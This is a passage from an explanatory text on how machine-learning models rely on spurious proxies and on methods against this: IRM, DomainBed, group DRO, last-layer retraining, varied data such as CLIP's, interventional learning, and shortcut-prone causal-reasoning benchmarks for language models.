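A third training environment could expose the problem. If cows there averaged 1 on each score, and other animals −1, the sum would average only 2 or −2, and no other combination of the scores would look the same in all three environments either. Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that, for data of this kind and a model whose parts are all linear, IRM's best solution ignores the proxies if there are more environments than independent proxy features, and otherwise uses them. Coloured MNIST has two environments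 and one proxy, but ordinary photographs may have hundreds of features that vary with location, and few datasets have hundreds of suitable environments.

For nonlinear networks, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that uses only reliable features on inputs like those in training and switches to the ordinary, proxy-based rule elsewhere. With 100 proxy features and one choice of the theorem's constants, it differs from the ideal rule on at most about four training examples in a million, so its IRM penalty is tiny. It can still be wrong almost every time if the proxies reverse. This proves that IRM's score can barely distinguish a bad solution from a good one, but not that training would find the bad one.

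### Ordinary training on equal terms

Researchers had proposed dozens of methods for coping with new environments, but had tested them with different networks and settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test of nine methods on seven image collections. Each collection has several environments, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same objects. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz hid one environment at a time, trained networks on the others and tested them on the hidden one. They tried 20 settings for each method and repeated the study three times, training 45,900 networks in all.

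No method beat ordinary training by more than one percentage point on average. The table compares ordinary training with IRM and with CORAL, which makes the average and spread of a network's features similar across environments.

| | Ordinary | IRM | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Settings chosen on the training environments* | | | |
| Coloured MNIST | 52.0% | 51.8% | 51.7% |
| All seven collections | 67.0% | 66.0% | 67.2% |
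| *Settings chosen on the hidden environment* | | | |
| Coloured MNIST | 58.5% | 70.2% | 57.6% |
| All seven collections | 68.9% | 69.2% | 69.1% |

IRM was clearly better on Coloured MNIST only when the researchers chose settings such as λ using results from the hidden environment. An engineer who doesn't yet know how conditions will change can't do that. Results in the training environments are a poor guide to λ, because a network that uses a proxy does well there. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that a method is incomplete unless it includes a way to choose its settings.

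DomainBed is weaker evidence about proxies than about unfamiliar images in general. In six of the seven collections, the environment changes how the pictures look but probably reveals little about the right answer. A network that fails on cartoons after training on photographs may never have learned what a cartoon dog looks like. Ordinary training also did well partly because the network was large and the cropping and colour of the training pictures were randomly varied. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe such changes as a way to remove features, and the changes help most if the engineer happens to vary the proxy.

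### Giving more weight to the exceptions

If engineers already know the proxy, they can use more direct methods. *Group distributionally robust optimisation*, or group DRO, sorts the training examples by label and proxy, so that waterbirds on land form one group and waterbirds on water another. It then minimises the highest of the groups' average losses. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* describes a version that gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each example's effect on the network by its group's weight.

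The researchers tested group DRO on Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI. In CelebA, a network has to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities, and very few of the blond people are men. MultiNLI, also called MNLI, is the collection of sentence pairs in which "never" tends to accompany contradictions. The table gives accuracy on the worst group, with average accuracy in brackets. "Equal sampling" means drawing training examples from every group equally often.

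| | Ordinary | Equal sampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% (97.0%) | 88.0% (95.1%) | 91.4% (93.5%) |
| CelebA | 47.8% (94.9%) | 83.3% (92.9%) | 88.9% (92.9%) |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% (82.8%) | 64.8% (81.2%) | 77.7% (81.4%) |

Group DRO helped little with the usual training settings. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without it. The networks had fitted almost every training example, including the rare ones, so every group's loss was already close to zero and reweighting the groups made little difference. The method helped when the researchers stopped training early or strongly penalised large network weights, either of which kept the networks from memorising the rare examples.

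Small groups are easier to memorise, so the researchers also added a term proportional to 1/√*n* to the loss of a group with *n* examples. This term is about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Combined with the penalty on large weights, the term raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

The choice of groups matters more than these refinements. DomainBed tested group DRO with whole environments as the groups, and it did no better than ordinary training on Coloured MNIST when the researchers chose settings on the training environments. This makes sense because colour predicts the label better than shape does in both of the original training environments, and so also in the worse of the two. If the groups were combinations of label and colour, a rule that followed colour would get every example in two groups wrong, while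 one that followed shape would get 75% right in each group. The method therefore replaces a proxy only if someone has identified it and labelled it in the training data.

### Retraining only the last layer

Group DRO changes the whole network, which may be unnecessary. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds pictures in which every bird had the matching background. Its worst-group accuracy was only 38.4% when the background could mislead it, but 94% when they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. That was about the same as for a network trained with no link between bird and background. The network had learned to recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions.

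One remedy is to replace only the last layer of a trained network, which computes a weighted sum of features to get the answer. Researchers train the new layer on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. This amounts to logistic regression and takes little computing time.

| | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
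| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

These gains are close to those of group DRO. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a later study that found ordinary training and group DRO produce features of similar quality, so much of group DRO's benefit may come from the last layer.

In an earlier experiment by Shah and colleagues, networks seemed to ignore a car or truck when a handwritten digit above it gave the answer. Kirichenko and colleagues found that if the digit agreed with the label in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a network given a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as one trained on vehicles alone, but not if the digit always agreed. A few exceptions can therefore lead a network to learn the causal feature even if its answers still mostly follow the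 proxy.

The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they had been pretrained on ImageNet, which contains many photographs of birds. Retraining the last layer also can't recover features that a network has not learned well. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with misleading textures, the share of images with conflicting shape and texture that it classified by shape rose from 21% to 34%. Training the whole network on those pictures raised the share to 81%. Like group DRO, last-layer retraining needs examples in which the proxy fails, though far fewer of them.

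### More data and more varied data

Varied training data may supply such examples even if no one has identified the proxy. Suppose a cue matches the answer 95% of the time in one source and 50% of the time in another. In an equal mixture, it matches 72.5% of the time and is much less useful. More data from the first source alone would leave the figure at 95%.

*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 image networks under 213 conditions. Most special training methods gave little protection against naturally occurring changes in the images. Training on larger and more varied collections of images sometimes helped, but most of the loss in accuracy remained.

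A year later, OpenAI's CLIP, which learned to match 400 million pictures from the internet with their captions, showed a much bigger improvement. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared it with a standard network trained on ImageNet. Both got 76.2% of ordinary ImageNet photographs right, but CLIP got 60.2% of sketches right and the standard network 25.2%. The researchers then fitted a classifier to CLIP's features using ImageNet's training pictures. Accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 percentage points, but average accuracy under changed conditions fell slightly, so much of the gain was specific to ImageNet.

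CLIP differed from earlier networks in its size, its use of language and its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, varied these separately and concluded that the variety of the training pictures explained most of the improvement. But variety can help simply because the training data already include the test conditions. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) sorted a large internet collection into natural photographs and artistic renditions, then trained CLIP networks on photographs alone. These networks did much worse on renditions, so a good part of CLIP's success with sketches seems to come from the sketches in its training data.

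CLIP networks also still use backgrounds to recognize objects. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested them on photos of animals against common and uncommon backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow and on grass. CLIP networks were considerably less accurate on the uncommon backgrounds, and their accuracy dropped more than that of networks trained on ImageNet. The comparison was somewhat unfair to CLIP because the researchers had picked backgrounds that misled a CLIP network.

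Combining data sources can create a proxy. Zech and colleagues' networks could use the hospital to predict pneumonia only because the training X-rays came from hospitals with different rates of the disease. Variety helps if the sources differ in ways that weaken the link between a proxy and the answer.

Researchers seldom know what was in the training data of the most capable current models. The models' size, training methods and surrounding software have also changed, so researchers can't tell from their higher scores on ARC-AGI-3 how much variety in the training data contributed.

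### Learning by acting

In all these methods, the learner receives examples that someone else collected. A learner that can act can also learn from the effects of its actions, as a version of Arjovsky and colleagues' earlier example shows. Suppose a pump's speed affects the pressure in a tank, and the pressure affects the reading on a gauge. All three are measured as differences from normal. The speed has a variance of 10, the pressure equals the speed plus noise with a variance of 10, and the reading equals the pressure plus noise with a variance of 1.

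In the machine's records, the pressure averages 9.5 when the gauge reads 10. The records fit equally well with the true account, in which the pump drives the pressure and the pressure drives the gauge, and with the reverse, in which the gauge drives the pressure and the pressure drives the pump. If all the noise follows a normal distribution, it is impossible to tell which account is true by collecting more records under the same conditions.

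An agent that can operate the machine can quickly test which control changes the pressure. It pushes the needle to 10 in four separate trials, and the pressure averages about zero. The typical error in that average is √20/√4, or about 2.2, so an average of 9.5 would have been more than four typical errors from zero. The agent then sets the pump's speed to 10, and the pressure averages about 10. It now knows to use the pump, although the gauge was the better predictor in the records.

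On Woodward's account of interventions, the agent has to push the needle for reasons unrelated to the pressure. Acting also helps only if it separates the cause from the proxy. The CoinRun agents acted millions of times during training, but running right always led to the coin, and they could not move the coin.

Agents can learn to experiment. In *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning*, Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained agents on many systems of variables, each with a new causal structure. The agents first gathered information, then made a choice that depended on the effect of an intervention. Agents that chose their own experiments did better than those given random ones. The systems had only a handful of variables, however, and unlike in most real tasks, the agents knew which phase was for gathering information.

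De Haan and colleagues corrected programs that had learned from recordings, such as the one that brakes when the brake light is on, by testing them in action. They trained a network that could act using any chosen subset of its inputs, then ran it in the environment to find which subsets earned the most reward. A driving program that relied on the brake light would soon fail to brake, revealing the problem. The method requires an environment where failure is harmless, such as a simulator.

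However, a learner does not always have to act during training. In *Passive Learning of Active Causal Strategies in Agents and Language Models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents to imitate an expert that experimented and then used what it had found. When later allowed to act, the agents also experimented, and they discovered causal relations that had not appeared in training. They had learned passively, but from records of interventions. Text contains many such records, including laboratory reports and instructions for finding a fault in a machine, so training on text does not confine a language model to correlations.

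### Fine-tuning language models on causal questions

Engineers can also train language models directly on causal problems. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked models which causal claims follow from a list of correlations. Most models did little better than guessing. Fine-tuning greatly improved their scores, but the improvement largely disappeared when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the questions.

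A related benchmark, CLadder, uses a program to generate yes-or-no questions. Each question describes a causal structure, gives some probabilities and asks, for example, whether an action would make an outcome more likely. Because the program can generate new questions, a model can't do well just by remembering old ones.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, found that a model can instead learn patterns in how a program writes the questions. Many questions give the chance of an outcome without some condition, then the chance with it, and ask whether bringing about the condition would increase the chance of the outcome. A model can nearly always answer correctly by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease", even when the question supplies seven probabilities. This is correct reasoning if nothing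 else influences both the condition and the outcome, but a model that always does it doesn't need to read the causal structure.

Clarke and colleagues tested how accurate a model could be using only such patterns by training a random forest, a simple method that combines many decision trees, on surface features of the questions. It got 87% right, about as many as current language models. They then fine-tuned four language models with between 3 billion and 32 billion parameters. The models' accuracy began at 52% to 64% and passed 80% after 2,000 examples and 94% after 16,000. All four improved at about the same rate despite their different sizes, which would be surprising if they were learning a difficult kind of reasoning.

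The best current models score above 90% on CLadder without fine-tuning by the researchers. Clarke and colleagues suspect that CLadder questions were in the models' training data, though they can't check. They removed the description of the causal structure, the background conditions or both from each question, and the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. In another test, they deleted single words or parts of words from questions and ran each version 100 times. Deleting "hard" from "hard-working" in one question changed GPT-5.2's answers from always right to almost always wrong.

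Clarke and colleagues also removed the first probability, the second or all of them, and accuracy stayed between 61% and 71%. They expected it to fall to 50% in every case, but a model can do better than that by guessing when one of the two important probabilities remains. If each is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 and one of them is 0.9, guessing that the other is lower will be right 90% of the time. Averaged over all values, this strategy is right 75% of the time. It can't explain scores above 50% when every probability is missing, though a model might guess some of those answers from the subject of the question.

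On CounterBench, a separate benchmark of causal questions, the leading models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, no better than guessing. This suggests that their success on CLadder was narrow. But the random forest, trained only on CLadder's surface features, scored 79.1% on CounterBench. So if two benchmarks share the same shortcuts, doing well on both is not good evidence of causal reasoning.

A better test would use questions on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Suppose half of patients have a mild illness and half a severe one. A drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 30% to 40% in severe ones, but doctors give it to 80% of severe cases and only 20% of mild ones. Then 50% of treated patients recover, compared with 70% of untreated ones. A model that just compares those two figures will predict that the drug lowers the chance of recovery. If it accounts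 for how doctors choose their patients, it will predict that treating everyone instead of no one would raise the recovery rate from 55% to 65%.
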